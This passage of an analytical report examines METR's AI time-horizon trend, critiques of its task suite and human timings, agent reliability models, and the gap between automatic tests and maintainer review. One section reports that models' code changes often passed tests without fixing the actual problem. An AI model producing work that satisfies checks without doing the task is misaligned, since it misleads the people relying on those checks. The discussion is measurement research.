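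Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public time horizons don't clearly confirm a second acceleration. If the pace had doubled across the industry in late 2025, and if the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon rise together, horizons should have started to double about every two months. TH2's estimate is 3.6 months, and two months is just outside its interval. The two findings could both be right, because Anthropic may be ahead of other companies, METR saw unreleased models there, and a trend fitted to older models as well would be slow to show a recent change. But the 3.6-month estimate doesn't prove that AI is now speeding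 up its own development, since horizons had already been growing that fast in 2024 and 2025.

### Exponential growth, a burst, or something faster

METR treats the growth as exponential because, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fit the data clearly better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. It saw no sign of levelling off, and without one, tiny differences in the data would put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

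That comparison ended just as the trend was changing, so it can't show what has happened since. Growth may have sped up once, with horizons doubling about every seven months until 2024 and every four months after that. The main alternative is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A plausible mechanism is that better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI.

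A mild acceleration in the growth of time horizons would be hard to detect in the data. A horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024 that doubles every four months would reach about 43 hours after two years. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would reach about 80 hours, a difference that is small compared with the uncertainty intervals METR reported in early 2026. If each took 10% less, it would reach about 280 hours, which would be hard to reconcile with models that can do about a week's work.

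A one-off jump can also look like acceleration. In a forum comment (*dprkay's Shortform*), dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress and suggested that the company made a substantial jump with its larger Mythos models, then improved 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump plus a steeper slope fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump raises the trend line once, while a steeper slope keeps widening the gap from the old trend. Much of the evidence is redacted, so this is only one reading of a chart with few points, and dprkay had to guess which models some of them represented.

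The expected slowdown had not shown up by November 2026. This is only weak evidence against the forecasters who thought it would come in 2026, because TH2's interval for the doubling time extends to 4.9 months and a slowdown that began in the summer would hardly affect the fit yet. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months tomorrow, two years of four-month doublings would still leave horizons about six times longer than under the old trend, or roughly 18 months ahead of it.

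A single change in growth rate in about 2024 is the simplest account that fits the public time horizons, but a gentle acceleration or the beginning of a slowdown would fit them nearly as well.

### The pace in other fields

All these doubling times come from software tasks. In 2025 METR also estimated horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a horizon of hours in one kind of work might have a horizon of seconds in another.

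If time horizons grow at similar rates in different fields, a forecaster could apply the software trend to other work and add a delay. A field where horizons are 100 times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind, which is almost four years at seven months per doubling or two years at 3.6 months. A field where they are 1,000 times shorter would be about six years behind at the slower rate or three at the faster one.

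Adding a fixed delay to METR's trend doesn't work if time horizons on real work grow at a different rate, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do. Naam used OpenAI's data on how well its models handled real work inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. On this view, agents are falling further behind the trend in real work, and adding a fixed delay would give dates that are much too early.

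Four months is a very short period for measuring growth, since METR's trend predicts only about one doubling in that time. Naam also had to infer recent models' METR horizons from their ECI scores, because METR hadn't measured them. The data is a good reason to doubt that time horizons grow as fast on real work as on the benchmark, but it can't establish a separate doubling time there.

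## Does the choice of tasks distort the trend?

Critics of METR's trend object to the choice of tasks and to how METR timed people on them. How much an objection matters to a forecast depends on whether it describes a level error or a slope error. A level error makes every horizon too long or too short by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. A slope error grows with task length or with the model's release date, and it changes the doubling time.

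A level error still shifts a forecast, but by a fixed amount. If the horizons on METR's chart are five times too long, agents will reach any given horizon 2.3 doublings later than the chart shows. That is a delay of 16 months if horizons double every seven months, or eight months if they double every 3.6 months.

A slope error does more damage the further ahead someone forecasts. Suppose the error grows with task length like this:

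recorded time = c × (true time)^k

Then log(recorded horizon) = log c + k × log(true horizon). The constant c only moves the trend line up or down, which is the level error. The exponent k changes the line's slope, so the true doubling time is k times the measured one.

### Who timed the tasks

*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's 2026 essay in the AI publication Transformer, contains the harshest criticism of the human times. METR found most of its testers through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per HCAST task. Witkin thinks the testers were too few and too alike to show how long humans in general take.

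Witkin also argues that METR gave the testers a reason to work slowly, because it paid them $50 to $100 an hour and offered a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. The incentive to work slowly was weaker than it sounds, because the bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. On a four-hour task, someone on $100 an hour would earn $100 by taking an extra hour and $400 by being the fastest. With four people on the task, a one-in-four chance of the bonus is worth $100, the same as the pay for the extra hour. If people did drag out the work, they could do it on tasks of any length, so this would mostly distort the level rather than the trend.

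The testers' lack of context is a more serious problem. As Kwa and colleagues found, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained METR's code. Witkin suspects that this gap grows with task length, because a very short task takes everyone about the same time, while an expert might finish a long one much sooner. That would be a slope error. The table shows its effect if each doubling of task length adds the same percentage to the error:

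| Error in the recorded times | True doubling time if METR measures 7 months | True doubling time if METR measures 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times too long at every length | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| Correct at one minute, 5 times too long at eight hours | 9.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Correct at one minute, 18 times too long at eight hours | 13.2 months | 6.8 months |
| Correct at one minute, half the true time at eight hours | 6.3 months | 3.2 months |

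Growth is still exponential in the third row. That row is probably too pessimistic, because knowing the code helps enormously with changes to METR's own software, whereas METR designed the tasks in its suite to need little context. The last row represents the opposite worry, raised by ErnestScribbler, that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

Some of Witkin's own evidence suggests that horizons have grown faster than METR's figures show. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin correctly concludes that the human times are too long, but this mainly affects the short tasks. If a ten-minute task includes five minutes of reading, the work itself takes half the recorded time, whereas subtracting five minutes from an eight-hour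 task barely changes its length. An AI whose horizon grew from the first task to the second would therefore have improved by 6.6 doublings instead of the recorded 5.6.

METR did not comment on the essay before Transformer published it, but METR's January 2026 note covers much of the same ground. It agrees that top engineers would be faster, and says consistency mattered most. The note also argues that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. That seems right for moderate errors, but not for one as large as in the third row.

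Witkin also predicted that an honest range of uncertainty for the human times would be "enormous". When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty, the uncertainty ranges around the time horizons grew by only 14%. But such a calculation can't detect a bias that all of METR's testers share.

### Fourteen tasks

For most of 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, argues that people were drawing far too many conclusions about timelines from so few tasks.

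One example in the post is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes, although it succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. The estimate was lower because the model failed all six tasks of two to four hours. Most of those were cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic was careful not to train its models to hack. If so, a safety decision about one skill lowered a number that people read as a measure of general software ability.

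Descriptions of every HCAST task are public, so a company that wanted a longer time horizon could buy or generate practice problems on the same topics. The post doesn't claim that any company has done this to look good on METR's chart. Companies have other reasons to train models in machine learning and cybersecurity, and OpenAI has said it targets these skills in its Codex coding models.

A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. In *General capability*, an essay on whether anyone can measure AI capability, Lewis (2026) roughly estimates that each extra 6% on METR's suite corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. In a suite of 228 tasks, 6% is about 14 tasks, so solving one more lengthens the horizon by about 5% on average. The effect is much larger near the top of the range, where there are few tasks. When METR excluded the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon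 fell by 40%, mostly because of the model's high scores on a handful of RE-Bench tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's logistic curve. Its author reproduced the trend from the models' overall scores, without knowing which tasks they had solved. In the comments, a METR employee fitted a different curve to the data and still found an exponential trend. Another commenter assumed no particular curve and got a similar trend with wider ranges. The METR employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores rising at a roughly steady rate. The rise in scores is a fact about AI, so if new models had stopped solving more tasks for a year, the horizon would have been flat for that year, whichever curve was used.

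The post's author also doubted that human time predicts difficulty for AI on tasks longer than a minute. One reader checked this by leaving out the SWAA tasks, which all take less than a minute. Success still fell with task length at almost the same rate, but human time explained only 51% of the variation in success between tasks, down from 83%. Someone from METR replied that the share explained always falls when the range of task lengths is narrower. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation. That is a good reply to the claim that the relationship isn't real, but task length still leaves about half of the variation unexplained on the tasks that matter for current models.

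Having only 14 tasks distorts the trend temporarily. If those tasks happened to be easy for AI, the trend would look too steep while the best models were reaching them and too flat afterwards. That could badly distort an estimate for 2025 alone.

In its January note, METR defends the long trend and says the most important results were a doubling time of six to seven months and an estimate that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. But forecasters now mostly use the faster, recent trend, which Kinniment and colleagues extrapolated to 200 hours in July 2027. The trend METR can defend best therefore gives a date about three years later than the recent trend does.

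### Training on the test, or on something like it

Models may also have seen the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify in METR's suite, 11 had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. METR reports a lower share for its revised suite, at 34 of 228 tasks.

If memorised answers were causing the trend, horizons should fall when METR removes the public tasks, and fall most for recent models. The horizons hardly changed, except for Opus 4.6's, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. So memorised answers probably explain very little of the trend.

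Removing the public tasks doesn't test for training on similar problems, because the private tasks cover the same subjects. METR's note acknowledges this problem. A company can train models on any task that a program can score. To avoid overstating what models can do in the real world, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those companies build for training, and the companies have far more money. METR also mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, so its long tasks may suit AI unusually well.

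The choice of tasks could seriously distort the trend's slope, because companies have increasingly trained models on problems that a program can check. Suppose that horizons on METR's suite double three times a year, and that one of those doublings comes from training on similar tasks. Horizons on other work would then double only twice a year. After two years, a forecaster who applied METR's trend to that other work would overestimate horizons by a factor of four. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but the possibility is probably the most damaging objection to using METR's trend to forecast jobs in general.

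The focus on software tasks weakens a forecast much less if the forecast depends on AI automating AI research, and foxphilip defends the focus for that reason in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. This defence applies only to the parts of research that resemble the tasks in METR's suite. In METR's November tests, models designed evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

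Outside software, a horizon may not be a meaningful measure. METR found horizons in mathematics about as long as in software, and horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter. A constant gap would be a level error. But a horizon is meaningful only if the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time predicted difficulty poorly when METR tried tasks about understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

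A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of a pocket calculator, which multiplies any two numbers correctly as long as the result fits, however long the multiplication would take a person. Someone could calculate a 50% time horizon for the calculator, but that number would not predict which problem the calculator will fail next.

### What does "exponential" describe?

Lewis makes a more general objection, arguing that no measure of AI capability is even an interval scale, where each step represents the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale because one degree is always the same increase in temperature. To say that something has doubled, a scale also needs a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C. In Lewis's view, measures of AI capability are more like marks on a maths test. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4, the first is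 probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

Time horizons may have this problem too, even though every hour is the same length. Hours measure how long tasks are, and Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder. If so, steady progress in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons. On METR's suite, OpenAI's o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 scored 70% and Opus 4.5 scored 75%, while the horizon roughly tripled from o3 to Opus 4.5.

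Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon also leads to absurd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis supports Lewis. They estimated each model's ability on a scale based on its odds of success, without converting the result into hours. When rescaled to fit METR's logarithmic chart, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart is therefore close to a plot of steadily rising ability with the vertical axis labelled in hours.

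In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, someone from METR argued that it is natural for the time a task takes to grow exponentially with its difficulty. A harder task often consists of several easier ones, just as getting groceries means driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If each level of difficulty combines several tasks from the level below, the time needed multiplies at each level. They also guessed that doubling an agent's horizon might speed up work on long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2.

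Lewis is right that a doubled horizon doesn't mean doubled capability, and that the chart can't show which of two upgrades was the bigger advance. But this objection barely weakens a forecast of when agents will complete half of all 200-hour tasks, because changing the units on the axis doesn't change the date on which a model reaches that level. A forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to extend the trend as a straight line, and the logarithmic scale is a reasonable choice because the trend has been fairly straight on it for years.

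The objection matters more to forecasts of superexponential growth. Going from a one-week to a two-week horizon may take much less new ability than going from one hour to two, or it may take more. Measuring tasks in hours doesn't show which, so a forecaster who assumes that doublings will get easier needs some other reason.

### Did the tasks cause the 2024 speed-up?

Lewis also suspects that the speed-up in 2024 came partly from the tests. METR's suite combines the single-step SWAA tasks with the longer HCAST tasks. Models' scores began to rise faster once they reached about 25% of the total, roughly where the SWAA tasks end.

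Small improvements make a bigger difference on tasks with many steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on one-step tasks rises by four percentage points. On 20-step tasks where any mistake means failure, it rises from 36% to 82%. Steady progress could therefore look like a sudden acceleration when models move from short tasks to long ones.

Lewis thinks something similar happened to Epoch AI's ECI, which began rising faster at about the same time. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. These benchmarks also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. If both measures changed in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive,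 because a real acceleration could have produced the same data.

The timing also doesn't quite fit, because GPT-4's horizon was already well beyond the longest SWAA tasks in 2023, a year before the trend sped up. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found fits the date of the speedup better.

Lewis's explanation weakens the claim that AI research got faster, but it makes the recent doubling time of about four months a better guide to the next few years. If AI didn't really speed up in 2024, then the same steady progress that produced seven-month doublings on short tasks produces four-month doublings on long ones. Accepting the explanation is therefore no reason to go back to a doubling time of seven months. A real burst caused by reinforcement learning could fade as companies run out of room to expand it, but a change in the tasks gives no such reason to expect a slowdown.

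This holds only if even longer tasks behave like the HCAST ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to assume they will, and that difficulty could rise unusually slowly or steeply beyond 30 hours. METR's newest tasks are longer and more open-ended, so the trend could bend again at the lengths where they begin, even if the pace of AI progress doesn't change.

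## How reliable must an agent be before it can work alone?

Few employers would let a person who fails half of their tasks work unsupervised, so an agent's 50% horizon is weak evidence about whether it can work alone. Employers would want to know how long a task the agent can complete at least 99% of the time. Nobody has measured that well, so forecasters have to infer it from the 50% horizon.

### The half-life model

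Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do this. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life. An agent that gets through h hours of work half the time also gets through the next h hours half the time, so it completes a task of length 2h a quarter of the time. For a task of length t:

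success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length therefore squares the success rate. The longest task an agent can complete with success rate p is:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon works out to 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon to 0.0145 times. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore be 80% reliable on tasks of up to about 5.2 hours, and 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the same agent would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks of up to 83 seconds.

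A constant failure rate makes sense if a task is a long series of steps, the agent has to get every step right, and it rarely recovers from a mistake. Ord found that the curve implied by a constant failure rate fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one fewer parameter.

People don't seem to fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant rate, they would have completed fewer than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes. It's also possible that the strongest testers account for most of the successes on long tasks.

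### A failure rate that seems to fall

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts. The figures for GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR.

| Agent | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
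| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | Just over 1 hour |

The large gap for Opus 4.6 may come mostly from the curve METR fits, which a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both changes were as large as possible, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with the two and a half hours the half-life model would predict.

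Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the half-life model, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. This finding persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

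The choice of curve matters most at the extremes. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the three curves give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve, slope of 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 20% |

The last two curves match on the long task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord reports a factor of 20 between the 99% horizons of Hamilton's Weibull curve and the logistic curve, although the two fit the data about equally well.

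Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling failure rate can't show that agents become more dependable once they are well into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would complete 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that would imply only 8% for eight-hour tasks. The agent would actually complete 36% of them, nearly all from the easier half, so its failure rate would seem to fall even though it is constant on each task.

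Running the same task repeatedly gives more information. Zhao used METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For several of the best models, they seemed to rise. The apparent rise is a fragile result, because on METR's newer suite it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

It also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this by giving two small open models chains of simple arithmetic. One of them, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. When the model was given the correct value at step 24 and asked to do the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate was about the same as on short tasks. Arithmetic chains are very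 different from agent tasks, but if agents behave similarly, splitting a long job into parts and checking each one would make them more reliable.

### Why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon

METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks. These tasks would have to be very short, which would make them harder to design and the human completion times less reliable. The result would also depend more on choices in the analysis and on broken tasks.

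Broken tasks are a serious problem at this level, because one faulty task in a hundred lowers a perfect agent's score to 99%. Many tests have a much higher share of faulty tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because other researchers had found errors in them.

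Some agents may have no 99% horizon, because they fail more than 1% of the time on even the most trivial tasks. Google DeepMind's new test, Humanity's First Exam, measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Answering correctly every time is a stricter standard than 99% on a single attempt. A model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right 100 times in a row only about 90% of the time.

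The 50% and 80% horizons have grown almost in parallel, so METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate. If it does, requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% delays a forecast by a fixed number of doublings. The delay is 6.1 doublings if the failure rate is constant, and 10.2 if success rates follow a Weibull curve with a shape parameter k of 0.6.

At 3.6 months per doubling, those delays are about 22 months and three years. At seven months per doubling, they are about three and a half and six years. At the faster rate, the naive extrapolation that puts the 50% horizon at 200 hours in July 2027 would put the 99% horizon at that length between May 2029 and August 2030. A forecaster who thinks agents must be 99% reliable to transform the economy should add years to a date based on the 50% trend, but can't say precisely how many.

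### What happens when an agent tries again

These curves show averages over many tasks. An employer cares more about whether the agent will succeed again on a task it has already done.

GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Retrying is therefore much less useful than a 50% success rate suggests. If every task were a coin flip, four attempts would solve 94% of them at least once. If only the inconsistent third were coin flips, four attempts would solve 65% of all tasks, and unlimited attempts would solve 67%. But all four attempts would succeed on 35% of tasks, compared with 6% if every task were a coin flip.

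METR's wider data has the same pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. About 60% would have been if the runs had been independent. In another analysis Zhao cites, the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, while the simple half-life model predicts a horizon four times shorter.

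The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time also appears in a working product. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Li (2026) tested a system that answers questions by searching a company's product documentation, running each of 739 questions ten times. The system found the right page at least once for 69.4% of questions, but all ten times for only 50.9%. Retrying could therefore help with only the 18.5% of questions for which it found the page on some runs but not others.

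An employer who can find out which tasks an agent always completes could let it do those unsupervised and keep the rest. But a few successes on a task are weak evidence that the agent will always complete it. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task would succeed in all of six attempts 53% of the time. To be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is at least 99%, an employer would need to see about 300 successes in a row.

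### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models are more reliable and not just more accurate. They ran 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 remaining τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as web research. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time. Their 12 measures covered consistency, robustness to these changes, whether agents could predict their own failures, and how much harm the failures did.

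Over 24 months of releases, agents' overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but were more easily disrupted by a change of wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their attempts had failed, and some of the latest were worse. That skill would be especially valuable for unsupervised work, because a person could then check only the doubtful results.

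Although consistency scores barely improved, agents may fail much less often than before. The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. If a newer model solves the same task four times out of five, its score drops to 0.36, even though it is more useful. The flat scores do show that agents still often fail at tasks they have completed in other runs, which matters if nobody is checking their work.

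The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

Failures also differ in how much damage they do. In the τ-bench runs, the newest models broke rules much less often, and most violations were minor, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports safety failures in 15.7% of attempts in a larger test of 12 models over 53,100 runs.

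### When 50% is enough and 99% is not

How reliable an agent has to be depends on the price of a run, the price of a check and the cost of an error that nobody catches. Suppose a task takes a person four hours at $50 an hour, or $200. An agent's run costs $10, and a person can check the result in half an hour for $25. These numbers are invented, and for now the person makes no mistakes and the check catches every failure. When the agent fails, the person does the task instead. If the agent's success rate is p, the average cost is:

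$10 + $25 + (1 − p) × $200

At a 50% success rate, the total is $135, about a third less than the cost of the person alone. The agent is worth using as long as it succeeds more than 17.5% of the time. But if the check took two hours, it would cost $100, the total at a 50% success rate would rise to $210, and the employer would do better without the agent.

Trying again after a failure costs another $35. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, a second attempt would save $100 of the person's time on average. If the tasks divide into thirds as GPT-5's did, two-thirds of the failures are on tasks that the agent never completes. A second attempt then succeeds one time in six and saves about $33 on average, less than the $35 it costs.

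An agent that works alone needs no check, but the employer pays for every error. The average cost is $10 plus the chance of failure times the cost of an undetected error:

| Cost of an undetected error | 50% agent alone | 99% agent alone | Success rate above which checking isn't worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $110 | $12 | Any |
| $1,000 | $510 | $20 | 96.9% |
| $50,000 | $25,010 | $510 | 99.95% |

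With a check, the 50% agent costs $135 and the 99% agent costs $37. If an error only means that someone has to redo the work later, even the 50% agent can work alone. If an error costs $1,000, the 99% agent can work alone but the 50% agent can't. If an error costs $50,000, 99% reliability is far too low, and the employer should keep paying for checks until the agent fails less than once in about 2,000 tasks.

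Real checks miss some failures. If this one misses a tenth of them and an undetected error costs $50,000, the average cost with a check rises to $2,625 for the 50% agent and $87 for the 99% agent. An unreliable agent can therefore be too expensive even when its work is checked. People make mistakes too, which lowers the standard agents have to meet. A person who made the same $50,000 mistake 1% of the time would cost $700 per task, more than the 99% agent working alone.

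A general reliability score is of limited use because the acceptable failure rate varies so much. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers set minimum results before running an agent and report each measure separately.

Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants and agents that work alone. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect, whereas an unattended customer service agent may issue a refund before anyone checks the decision. This probably makes the 50% horizon a better guide to the research route than to the labour route. Much of the code in AI research comes with tests, and many failed runs waste only computing time. But an unnoticed error in an experiment could mislead a whole research project, and an automatic test might not catch it.

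## How much worse do agents do on messy and hard-to-check work?

An agent that is reliable on METR's tasks may still struggle in an ordinary job, where the instructions are incomplete and no program scores the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improve at both about equally fast. If real work follows the same pattern, messiness moves the forecast date back by a fixed amount. There is much less evidence about work that depends on judgement, and it looks less favourable to agents.

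### What makes a task messy

Suppose an agent has to make an online shop load faster. In a tidy version of the task, it gets a private copy of the site, a target load time and a program that measures the result. In a messy version, it works on the live site from vague complaints while a colleague edits the same code, and a mistake could stop all sales.

Kwa and colleagues turned this difference into a score by giving each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each of 16 factors it had. Several factors are about feedback, such as whether the agent has to find its own way to check its work and whether the instructions leave out the scoring criteria. Others are about whether the environment changes while the agent is working, whether a resource can run out, and whether a mistake is permanent. The factors also include whether the situation is new and whether the agent has to look for information.

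On HCAST tasks, each extra messiness factor lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task and its success curve has a slope of 1, adding one factor reduces its chance to 42%, the same as making the task about 1.4 times as long. Adding five factors instead reduces it to 10%, the same as making the task nine times as long. Agents' time horizons would have to double 3.2 times to make up for that, which would take almost a year if they double every 3.6 months and almost two years if they double every seven.

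This is an average, and agents did well on some messy tasks and poorly on some tidy ones. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in performance that task length did not.

Kwa and colleagues then compared progress on the messier tasks with progress on the tidier ones. They found similar trends and no sign that agents had stopped improving on the messier tasks. But the tasks weren't very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A program also graded the agents' work on every task, so the comparison can't show how fast agents improve at work that no program can grade.

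The researchers also read samples of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failures. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Agents still seemed to struggle most where they had no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves.

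### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Software is useful for studying how the scoring method affects results, because a program and a person can both score the same piece of work. Holistic scoring means judging whether someone could use the work as it is, not only whether it passes automatic tests.

METR first compared automated tests with human review in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects and had its own staff review the results. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code was ready to use. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and messy formatting. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix even the code that passed.

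A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), drew on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. An agent solves a problem by submitting a code change that passes the project's tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems. All the changes they saw had passed the tests, and METR didn't tell them which were written by AI.

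Maintainers disagree with each other, and their standards change. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under automatic scoring, and 35 points lower without the adjustment.

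The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as a change that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the change broke other parts of the program. The most serious was that it didn't fix the original problem, even though it had passed tests written to check that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its changes passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

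METR also converted the results into time horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon with automatic tests | 50% horizon with maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons aren't comparable with those on METR's main chart, because SWE-bench's time estimates assume an engineer who already knows something about the code. The horizons are also rough, since most of the tasks take similar amounts of time. But the difference between the columns is large. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap is 2.6 doublings, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate and a year and a half at the older one.

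METR warns against reading a trend into the table, even though the gap is smallest for the oldest model. Its 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which is too wide to be useful.

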